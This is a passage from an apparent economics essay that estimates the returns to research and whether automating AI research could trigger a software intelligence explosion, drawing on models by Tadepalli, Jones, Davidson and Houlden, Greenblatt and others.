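| Bloom and colleagues' count, 1930 to 2015 | 23% | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The correction raises r in every case, but only the slowest growth rate takes it past the threshold.

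The 49% may also be too high. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the entire rise in pay inequality among graduates to selection, but some of it may have other causes. In their sensitivity test, the estimated fall in ability is about 15% smaller if other causes account for a tenth of the rise.

The patent data are another check. If output doubles with every standard deviation of ability and the ablest people always go into research, raising research's share of the workforce from 0.6% to 1.4% lowers average output by about 18%. If the ablest people go to college and graduates then enter research regardless of ability, the fall is about 37%. A 49% fall requires output to rise even more steeply with ability. It also implies that more than doubling the share of the workforce in research raised total research ability per worker by only 17%.

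More direct evidence supports a decline in average ability but doesn't establish its exact size. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on a military aptitude test in two national surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. People who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey than in the earlier one. People in other jobs showed no such change.

Patent records show a similar trend. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience and the growing burden of knowledge could each explain some of this gap.

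The model also holds people's underlying abilities fixed, so it measures only the effect of who enters research. Better schooling may have offset part of the decline. If researchers had improved by 0.63% a year, the rate Charles Jones attributes to schooling for American workers in general, r would fall from 1.08 to 0.74. This adjustment is probably too large, since researchers already had degrees in 1960.

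A rival explanation is that research hasn't become less productive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and colleagues, used more than four decades of data on American firms. According to a summary by Goldschlag and Ozimek for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the study found that firms still got at least as many ideas per research dollar, and that ideas still helped them grow about as much. It found that growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms, whether or not they had new ideas.

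If that is right, neither weaker researchers nor harder problems caused the slowdown. But the study uses patents to measure ideas, and the citation evidence suggests that later inventors' patents were less valuable. Firms could produce as many patents per dollar as before even if the average patent contributed less.

### Why copies of an AI system are different

A second copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so a company that adds one doesn't have to settle for the next best candidate, as it might when hiring another person. The part of the human penalty that comes from selection therefore doesn't apply.

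Copying also makes the best researcher more valuable. In the town of 10,000 people with a tail index of 2, about one person has an ability of at least 100. The 100 most able people have a total ability of 2,000, while 100 copies of someone with an ability of 100 would have a total of 10,000. But the copies would share the same blind spots and could duplicate each other's work.

How to adjust an estimate of λ for AI depends on how economists made it. If they inferred λ from headcounts while the share of people in research was rising, their estimate is too low for AI copies. In the bell-curve case above, for example, doubling the research share raises output as much as an exponent of 0.76 would. Removing this effect from an estimated λ of 0.6 would raise it to about 0.79. If Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 had this bias, correcting it would raise their median r from 1.2 to about 1.6, but duplication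 may explain part or all of why their λ is below 1.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so their estimate of β includes any effect of selection that their count of researchers does not capture. Correcting both parameters for the same decline in ability would count that decline twice.

Selection and duplication can in principle be told apart. Ekerdt and Wu point out that selection makes researchers' pay more unequal as their share of the workforce rises, whereas duplication reduces the value of an extra researcher without changing how ability varies between people.

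AI companies can still face a similar trade-off when computing power is scarce. They may run their most capable system on the hardest problems and a cheaper, weaker one on the rest, which would lower average quality as the number of systems grows. But this is a choice about how to use limited hardware, and with more hardware they could run more copies of the best system. A larger research budget can't create more people like the most able scientist.

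### Able people who do something else

So far, research has hired the most able people available, but they may earn more elsewhere. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991). *The Talent Equation* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2025) cites their conclusion that growth depends on where talented people work.

In the 1991 model, the most talented people choose the occupation in which talent earns the most. In some countries that is starting and running businesses, which improves technology, while in others it is rent-seeking, gaining wealth at other people's expense by, for example, lobbying for a monopoly or taking bribes. The most talented entrepreneur's ability determines how fast technology advances, so growth slows when the most talented people become rent-seekers, even if many others still start businesses.

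The same change can greatly reduce research input without changing the number of researchers. Suppose the 100 most able people in the town of 10,000 become lawyers, and the next 100 replace them as testers. The testers' total ability falls from 2,000 to 828. The headcount would not change, so an economist who relied on it would conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny found that countries with more engineering students grew faster, and those with more law students grew more slowly. This is weak evidence of causation, since fast-growing industries also attract students to engineering.

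### Barriers to becoming a researcher

Some people never get the chance to use their talent because of discrimination, unequal education or social norms. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow measured the effect of these barriers on growth in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019). In 1960, white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers, and by 2010 they made up 62%. The study assumes that natural talent for each occupation is distributed in the same way across groups, so that differences in who does which job come from these barriers. It attributes 20 to 40% of the growth in output per person between 1960 and 2010 to better use of talent.

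That figure covers the whole economy, and most of the gain came from people doing ordinary work that suited them better. The change in research was smaller. In Ekerdt and Wu's updated data, the share of white male graduates doing research fell from 10.3% in 1960 to 7.1% in 2021, while the share of white female graduates rose from 2.6% to 3.2%. *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth* (Brouillette 2025) reports that women made up 3% of American inventors in 1976 and 14% in 2023.

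The loss from such barriers depends on whom they keep out. Suppose women make up 3% of inventors, men and women have the same distribution of ability, with a tail index of 2, and the total number of inventors is fixed. If the barriers discourage only the less able women, the few who become inventors are exceptional, and raising women's share to half would increase inventors' total ability by 22%. If the barriers instead keep out women of every ability equally, the gain would be 39%, because research has also lost many of the most able women.

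Research on "lost Einsteins" suggests that the second kind of barrier is common. Chetty defines them as people who could have become successful innovators but lacked the right opportunities (Marketplace, *Why "lost Einsteins" are hurting our economy*, 2017). Bell, Chetty and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

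They also found that these groups were as scarce among inventors of highly cited patents as among all inventors. A better explanation for this is that many able children never consider inventing as a career, because if only the less able had stayed away, those who remained should have been unusually successful. Children who grew up among inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, often in the same field, and girls were influenced by female inventors but not by male ones.

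Jaravel, who worked on the original research, argues in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier* (2025) that opening up careers in innovation could bring economic gains comparable to those of a major technological revolution. The fourfold figure is an upper limit for such a policy, because it holds only if every difference between groups comes from lack of opportunity and four times as many inventors could find work.

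### Education policy and research policy

A research subsidy raises the number of researchers, but if it doesn't widen the supply of talent, it draws in less able people, and the government gets a smaller increase in total ability than in the number of researchers. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 2, adding 10% more researchers from the same population raises total ability by only 4.9%. Widening the pool of potential researchers by 10% while keeping the number of researchers fixed also raises it by 4.9%, and doing both raises it by 10%.

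Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato reached a similar conclusion in *Tapping into Talent* (2020), using Danish data. According to Ekerdt and Wu's summary, they found that research subsidies are less effective than in standard models, because the most able people tend to enter research first. They also found that the subsidies are more effective when combined with subsidies for education. When Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002, the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially.

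A research subsidy also works faster because it can attract people who are already qualified, while an education subsidy may take a decade or more to produce its first researchers. Expanding education is different from widening the pool of talent. Average ability fell both when the Danish programme added places and when the American expansion of college added graduates. The policy in *Tapping into Talent* instead helps talented young people who couldn't otherwise afford to study.

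### Why better allocation is a one-off gain

Removing a barrier adds people to the pool of potential researchers, P, but the pool can't grow beyond the whole population. Once everyone has a fair chance, P rises only as fast as the population. Better allocation therefore raises q or N only once, and the boost to growth fades as it would after any other one-off rise.

With a β of 2.4 and κ at 1, the 22 to 39% gain from equal numbers of male and female inventors would eventually make technology 9 to 15% more advanced. Even quadrupling the number of inventors at the same average quality would make it only 54% more advanced, with λ at 0.75. Research effort takes about 32 years to quadruple at its recent growth rate of 4.3% a year.

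A one-off gain from better use of talent can still raise growth for generations, because barriers fall slowly and people have long careers. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that better use of talent supplied 20 to 40% of the growth in output per person in the half-century after 1960. If output per person grows by 2% a year and the same share comes from better use of talent, growth will fall to between 1.2 and 1.6% a year once the last barrier is gone and its effects have ended, unless another source of growth makes up the difference.

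## Tasks that no number of weaker researchers can do

When research draws in weaker people, average ability falls, but in all the equations so far, enough of them can still match a few outstanding researchers. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for AI research, arguing that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford. The alternative is to split research into tasks, some of which weaker researchers cannot do at all. Hiring more of them then leaves the hardest work undone.

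### Research as a set of tasks

The approach comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which describes an economy where machines take over tasks one by one. The tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one doesn't remove the need for the others. To develop a new loaf, a bakery has to think of a recipe, mix the dough, bake it and taste the result. A machine that mixes a thousand batches of dough an hour helps little if only three people can taste the results. As machines speed up some tasks, progress depends increasingly on the tasks that people still do. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and it is why the 2019 paper emphasized full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

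The strength of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When σ is 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. When σ is 0.5, the tasks combine as if people did them one after another. If two tasks take a day each, even a machine that does one of them instantly only cuts the project from two days to one. When σ is 1 or more, rapid progress on some tasks can speed up research without limit.

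### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies this to an AI company with a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of computers. People can do every research task, while AI can do only some. Better technology changes two things:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. A tenfold rise in efficiency is like having ten times as many AI researchers.

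The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 100 people and a σ of 0.5. The AI workforce is the number of people the computers could match on tasks that AI can do. Each entry is the company's research output, measured as the number of people needed to produce the same output without AI.

| AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
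| 9,000 | 396 | 5,263 | 9,100 |
| 90,000 | 400 | 9,174 | 84,104 |

The first column shows why efficiency alone eventually adds little output. A hundred times as many AI researchers raise output by only 11%, from 360 to 400. The 100 people can leave half of the tasks to AI and do the other half twice as fast. Even if AI did its half in no time, research would go at most four times as fast as without AI.

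In the first row, output doesn't change when the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 90% to 99%, because the company has only 1,000 researchers' worth of labour in total. To put AI researchers on a new task, the company has to take them off another one. Output can keep growing only if AI becomes able to do more tasks and the AI workforce also grows.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Both limits have to rise fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas. As before, let η be the percentage by which the AI workforce grows when technology improves by 1%. Let χ (chi) be the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Growth then becomes explosive if

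λη > β, and

λχ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition, on efficiency, is the usual explosion threshold. The second, on capability, is easier to meet when σ is higher. If σ is 0.5, for example, halving the human-only share quadruples the amount of research that people's limited time allows.

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives two versions of the returns to research, r. Both must be above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly growth accelerates. In the earlier condition, κθ + λη > β, the gains from better researchers and more researchers add up, so a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other, whereas here a surplus of AI labour can't make up for tasks that AI can't do.

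In this model, growth can explode even though AI never takes over the last task, provided the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough. If that share stopped shrinking, research could still speed up enormously, but it could not accelerate forever. With the share stuck at 1% and σ at 0.5, for example, research could reach at most 10,000 times what the people would achieve alone.

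### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends in AI, using six inputs.

| Input | Central value | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | Falling computation needed for a fixed result |
| Growth in research input | 2.4 times a year | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth in the time horizon of AI systems | 6.9 times a year | METR's tests since 2023 |
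| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | A study separating software from training compute |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | Time that people took on METR's tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | An economic model of AI automation |

Comparing the first two rows gives the efficiency returns. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, so the returns are 1.07, slightly above the 1 needed to keep up the pace.

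Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. The tail index describes how much research work consists of long tasks. With a tail index of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before. The capability returns are 3.45, counting only the growth that comes from software.

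These central values meet both conditions, but the uncertainty is large. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of cases and the capability returns in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49% of cases, which produced an explosion. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

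The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. One estimate, based on the falling price of running AI models, is 3.2 times a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 1.1 times a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. If research input were defined to include computing power for experiments, it would grow by about 3.2 times a year, and the efficiency returns would fall to 0.8.

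The capability estimate of 3.45 is also uncertain. The tail index of 1.31 is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks over one hour gives an index of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

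### Quality within a task

Tadepalli's original objection still partly applies to this model. Within a single task, AI that works outstandingly well counts the same as AI that works adequately at low cost. If choosing a research direction is one task and first-year students can do it at all, enough of them can replace Radford at it.

Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It is reasonable for a task such as fixing a bug, where any working fix will do and low-effort attempts are nearly as useful as high-effort ones. It is much less convincing for choosing a research direction, because many mediocre proposals can't replace a good one.

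The model therefore treats some important gains in quality as gains in quantity. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count as more efficient, not more capable, because people can already choose research directions. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, since its computers only run AI researchers. An explosion could meet both conditions and still stall because the company couldn't run enough experiments.

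### The marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that people discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Benjamin Jones (2025) turns this question into a calculation in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The model treats separately the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at each one, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. It applies to any field, and the machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers.

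A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines. When the machines become slightly more productive, the immediate percentage increase in the speed of progress equals the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of spending. If machines account for a third of the budget, roughly the non-labour share of American research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.33%.

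That return falls as the machines improve, because their tasks no longer hold research back. After a tenfold improvement, with σ at 0.5, another 1% improvement adds only 0.14%. The quality exponent, κ, is therefore not constant in this model. The next table shows the immediate effect of larger changes, starting with machines doing half of the tasks.

| Change in the machines | Speed of progress compared with before |
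|---|---|
| 10 times as productive at the tasks they do now | 1.7 times |
| 100 times as productive | 2.0 times |
| Infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| No more productive on average, but take over all human tasks | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

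Even infinite intelligence only slightly more than doubles the speed of progress if it applies only to tasks machines already do. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest require equipment such as telescopes, progress becomes just 1.44 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over about half of the tasks people now do. Benjamin Jones therefore expects large gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and smaller gains in drug development or particle physics.

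These results depend heavily on σ. The value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Bottlenecks between people may differ from bottlenecks between people and machines, but past improvements in computing suggest that the second kind also matter. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

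As in Tadepalli's model, quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task, so machines that are twice as good at their tasks have the same effect as machines that cost half as much.

The two papers seem to disagree about what will hold AI research back. Jones concludes that it matters more for AI to take over new tasks than to improve at its current ones, while Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely to be the limit. They differ mostly because they consider different stages of automation. Jones considers the effect of a sudden improvement while people still perform many tasks, which corresponds to the left side of the table for the company with 100 people. Tadepalli's estimates imply that the human-only share shrinks quickly, so the company soon moves to the right side, where it needs a larger AI workforce. If some tasks remain hard to automate, Jones's conclusion will hold for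 longer.

### Uneven success at research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents may not explain the whole increase, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

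The type of work made a larger difference than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two ranges of task length. The two types of task may also differ in length, but the gap casts doubt on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length. If some short tasks remain difficult, a longer time horizon will overstate how much work AI can take over.

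If agents succeed on 25% of tasks of a given type, they may have a one-in-four chance at every task, or they may always solve a quarter of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the first case, eight independent attempts at a task give a 90% chance that at least one will work, so a company can make up for poor quality with numbers, as long as it can tell which attempt succeeded. In the second case, eight attempts still solve only a quarter of the tasks. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

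Some failures look like a lack of ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. It notes that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress.

Planning may be another such task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI classified agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agents did more work across the phases between January and August 2026, but they still rarely did high-level planning. This could mean that agents plan badly, or only that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

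In interviews summarized by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized AI agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI is starting to contribute such ideas, the share of research tasks that only people can do is shrinking, even among the hardest tasks.

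The usage figures give a rough sense of how much that share matters. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Suppose both figures applied to one company, each agent workday were worth a human one, and σ were 0.5. The company would do 1.79 times as much research as its people would alone, and only 1.83 times as much with unlimited agents. If its agents could instead do half of the tasks, it would do 3.4 times as much with the same 5.7 workdays. The assumptions are crude, but the calculation shows how adding agents can produce little extra research when the range of tasks they can do stays the same.

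### A search too large for brute force

The Jacobian conjecture in mathematics is a clear case in which a good idea achieved more than any feasible number of attempts could. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another point. The conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions, a map that is reversible near every point but sends three different points to the same place.

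Anyone can verify this with a short calculation. Finding the map is much harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map of this kind to be reversible near every point, 1,329 coefficients must all equal zero, but each of its three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to find such a map.

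Even if each of the map's 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps to test. Testing them all would also miss this counterexample, which has coefficients as large as 12.

The right idea makes the search tiny. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, so three different pairs of polynomials produce the same cubic, and the multiplication can't be reversed. A suitable three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map gives the counterexample. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one works.

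Some finite number of random attempts would have found the map, but when that number is far beyond what anyone could carry out, treating the task as impossible for weaker researchers is a good approximation. Once somebody had thought of the construction, many mathematicians could have checked the three cases, so a better researcher's idea can make additional researchers useful again.

Tao worked out this explanation afterwards, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map or how many attempts failed first. People also contributed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who verified the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the original announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. In Tadepalli's model, even this discovery would count as a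 gain in efficiency, because the model assumes that people can do every research task, including one that no mathematician had managed.

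## Converting more capable AI researchers into an equivalent number of copies

Tadepalli's model has two conditions for an explosion, one on the amount of AI labour and one on what AI can do. The main forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use a single condition. They count an improvement in capability as the number of extra copies of the old system that would speed up research by the same amount. For example, if one new baker speeds up testing as much as three old ones, the forecast counts the new baker as three.

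### What it means for software to double

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in early 2025 that AI systems doing all AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Their argument depends on r, the returns to research, which here counts doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden extended this work later that year with a definition of "double" that covers every way software can improve.

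In the simplest case, software counts as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers. Better software can also make each copy faster or more capable. If that improvement speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, it also counts as one doubling. Davidson and Houlden call the assumptions behind this conversion speculative.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

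Davidson and Houlden start their estimate with computer vision, the field with the best data. Each time the number of vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, so training a model to a given standard took less computation. They then make five adjustments. The last column below repeats the calculation without the adjustment for capability.

| Step | r | r without the capability step |
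|---|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More capable models: multiply by 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements after initial training: multiply by 1.45 | 4 | 2.0 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | 1.5 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware: multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The first cut accounts for growing computing power, which in the past let researchers run more experiments each year. A company with fixed hardware can't do this. The second accounts for the possibility that larger machines also offered new easy improvements at each scale. In an OpenAI estimate that avoids this problem by holding performance fixed, efficiency doubles every 16 months, compared with 9 months in the original data. The third assumes that software can improve about ten-billion-fold before reaching its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero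 along the way.

Without the capability step, r ends up well below the explosion threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution for r that runs from a third of the median to three times the median. The chance that r exceeds 1 is 58% if the median is 1.2 and 27% if it is 0.6.

The median forecast of accelerating progress depends on AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper to run. An appendix to their paper seems to contradict this, because it leaves out capability and still gets an r of 1 to 2. It lowers the original 1.4 to about 1, since better training methods reduce running costs by less than they reduce training costs. It then raises the figure to account for techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. But the appendix applies none of the three cuts, which would reduce its range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

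### Why one doubling counts as two

The capability step relies on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. When training efficiency doubles, a company can use the same computers to train a model that would once have needed twice as much computation.

The new model is more capable, so it produces more with each unit of computing power. Davidson and Houlden estimate this gain at about 1.2 doublings of output based on small machine-learning experiments, and about 2 based on studies of human productivity. The new model is also smaller than an equally capable model trained by the old method, so it needs less computation to run. This adds half a doubling, giving totals of 1.7 and 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2.

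In the notation used here, with technology measured by training efficiency, the condition for an explosion is

r × (κθ/λ + η) > 1

Quality contributes κθ/λ, or 1.5 doublings, and cheaper copies contribute η, or 0.5, for a total of 2. Since r is 0.6 before this conversion, it becomes 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The next table shows how much the result depends on the conversion.

| Doublings of copies that match one doubling of training efficiency | Median r after conversion | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
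|---|---|---|
| 0.5, counting only cheaper copies | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1, with no capability adjustment | 0.6 | 27% |
| 1.7, from small experiments | 1.02 | 51% |
| 2, Davidson and Houlden's choice | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5, from human productivity | 1.5 | 68% |

Neither source for the conversion measures AI research directly. The experiments involve toy problems, and the human studies need a further assumption about how much training computation produces a given difference in ability. Yet the choice between them determines whether the median forecast is barely at the threshold or well above it.

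### How the conversion absorbs the parallelization penalty

Davidson and Houlden's side calculation doesn't apply the parallelization penalty to extra speed. With λ at 0.6, doubling everyone's speed is therefore equivalent to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, doublings of the number of copies. (The match with the figure from the small experiments is a coincidence.) When the model applies the penalty to these imaginary copies, it removes exactly what the conversion added, so counting speed as extra copies doesn't change its effect on progress.

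The exchange rate therefore has to rise when λ falls. If λ is 0.4, doubling everyone's speed is worth 2.5 doublings of the number of copies. A forecaster who lowers λ without raising the exchange rate undervalues faster researchers, because the model then treats their extra speed as if it caused crowding.

Greater capability may also avoid the λ penalty, as greater speed does. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of output per unit of computing power as one doubling of copies, with no adjustment for λ. If so, the 1.5 doublings from quality should count as 2.5. Adding the half-doubling from copies that need less computing power gives 3, which would raise the median r to 1.8.

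### More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that once AI matches top human researchers, each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms might give a company three times as many copies. Each copy would also think 1.25 times as fast and be more able by about 1.2 standard deviations of the ability found among people in the same profession.

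Greenblatt attaches "huge error bars" to the last number. It rests partly on exam results, in which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. In programming contests, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation at each step. Other comparisons suggest larger gains, with 2 to 6 standard deviations based on the relationship between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

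Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. A company that started with 20,000 copies thinking at 50 times human speed would end the year with 20 million thinking at 200 times human speed. Each would be about six standard deviations more capable than the best humans.

An alternative version measures ability by rank. Each tenfold increase moves AI up 20-fold in rank, such as from the 2,000th-best programmer to the 100th-best. Greenblatt thinks this version may work better near the top of the human range but predicts overly slow progress beyond it. For example, the best Go program that developers could build today would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths, a result that ranking predicts poorly.

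Greenblatt's breakdown gives a rough check on Davidson and Houlden's conversion. At their rate of 2, a tenfold increase in effective compute is equivalent to 100 times as many copies. With their exponents of 0.3 on copies and 0.5 on speed, those copies would make research four times as fast, while the extra copies and speed in Greenblatt's breakdown would make it only 1.55 times as fast. For the conversion to hold, greater ability has to account for the rest.

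Suppose each standard deviation of ability doubles a researcher's output, as the patent data roughly suggest, and extra output has the same exponent as speed. Research would then be 2.4 times as fast, which is equivalent to having 17 times as many copies rather than 100 times as many. The median r would fall to about 0.74. To make research four times as fast, each standard deviation would have to multiply a researcher's output by 4.8.

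Greenblatt puts the gap between a median employee at an AI company and its few best researchers at about three standard deviations. One of the best would produce as much as eight median employees if output doubles with each standard deviation, and as much as about 110 if it rises 4.8-fold. A factor of 110 is a lot to assume without measuring it, although Greenblatt thinks the best AI researchers are far better than the median, and patents may be a poor guide to their work.

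### Returns in other kinds of software

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test how much each change raises its rating. Extra computing time also raises the rating, so the researchers could convert better play into an equivalent amount of computing time. AI research has no such measured conversion between quality and quantity.

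They estimated an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, using the number of tests as research input. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Their median estimates exceeded 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but these were even less certain because each relied on a single average growth rate.

An r above 1 also means different things in these fields. The vision data measure how much computation a model needs for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither shows how many more AI researchers a company could run. Epoch AI therefore warns that 1 is not always the relevant threshold.

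Limited computing power for experiments could also hold research back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on this problem. OpenAI's growth after 2022 shows how large the effect could be. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while AI algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year. If computing accounts for two thirds of research costs, r is about 0.95 when both inputs grow. If automation increases only labour, r falls to about 0.32.

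Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter for this reason. They argue that the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so companies have never been able to run more of them each year. If they had cut it by two thirds instead, their median r would be about 0.53.

### What a point of capability adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues keep capability and copies separate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and write the effective number of AI researchers as

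C^γ × K

K is the computing power that runs the researchers, and C is e raised to the power of the index score. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how many extra copies a gain in capability is equivalent to, and it equals κ/λ when C measures quality. Estimates of γ derived from research on how far extra computation in running a model can replace computation in training it range from 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one more point on the index has the same effect as 16 to 35% more copies.

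Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, equivalent to between one and two doublings of copies. This is close to the 1.2 to 2 doublings that Davidson and Houlden attribute to capability. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that their estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

They then calculate how much each point must add to research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. The condition is

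r × (proportional rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between effective compute and the index. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. With r at 1, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI coding tools. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, while the 15% threshold would require a nearly twelvefold gain.

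Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. Any percentage gain in engineers' productivity also raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

The threshold is also uncertain. The table shows its value for different estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

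| Annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort needed per point | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 12 times |
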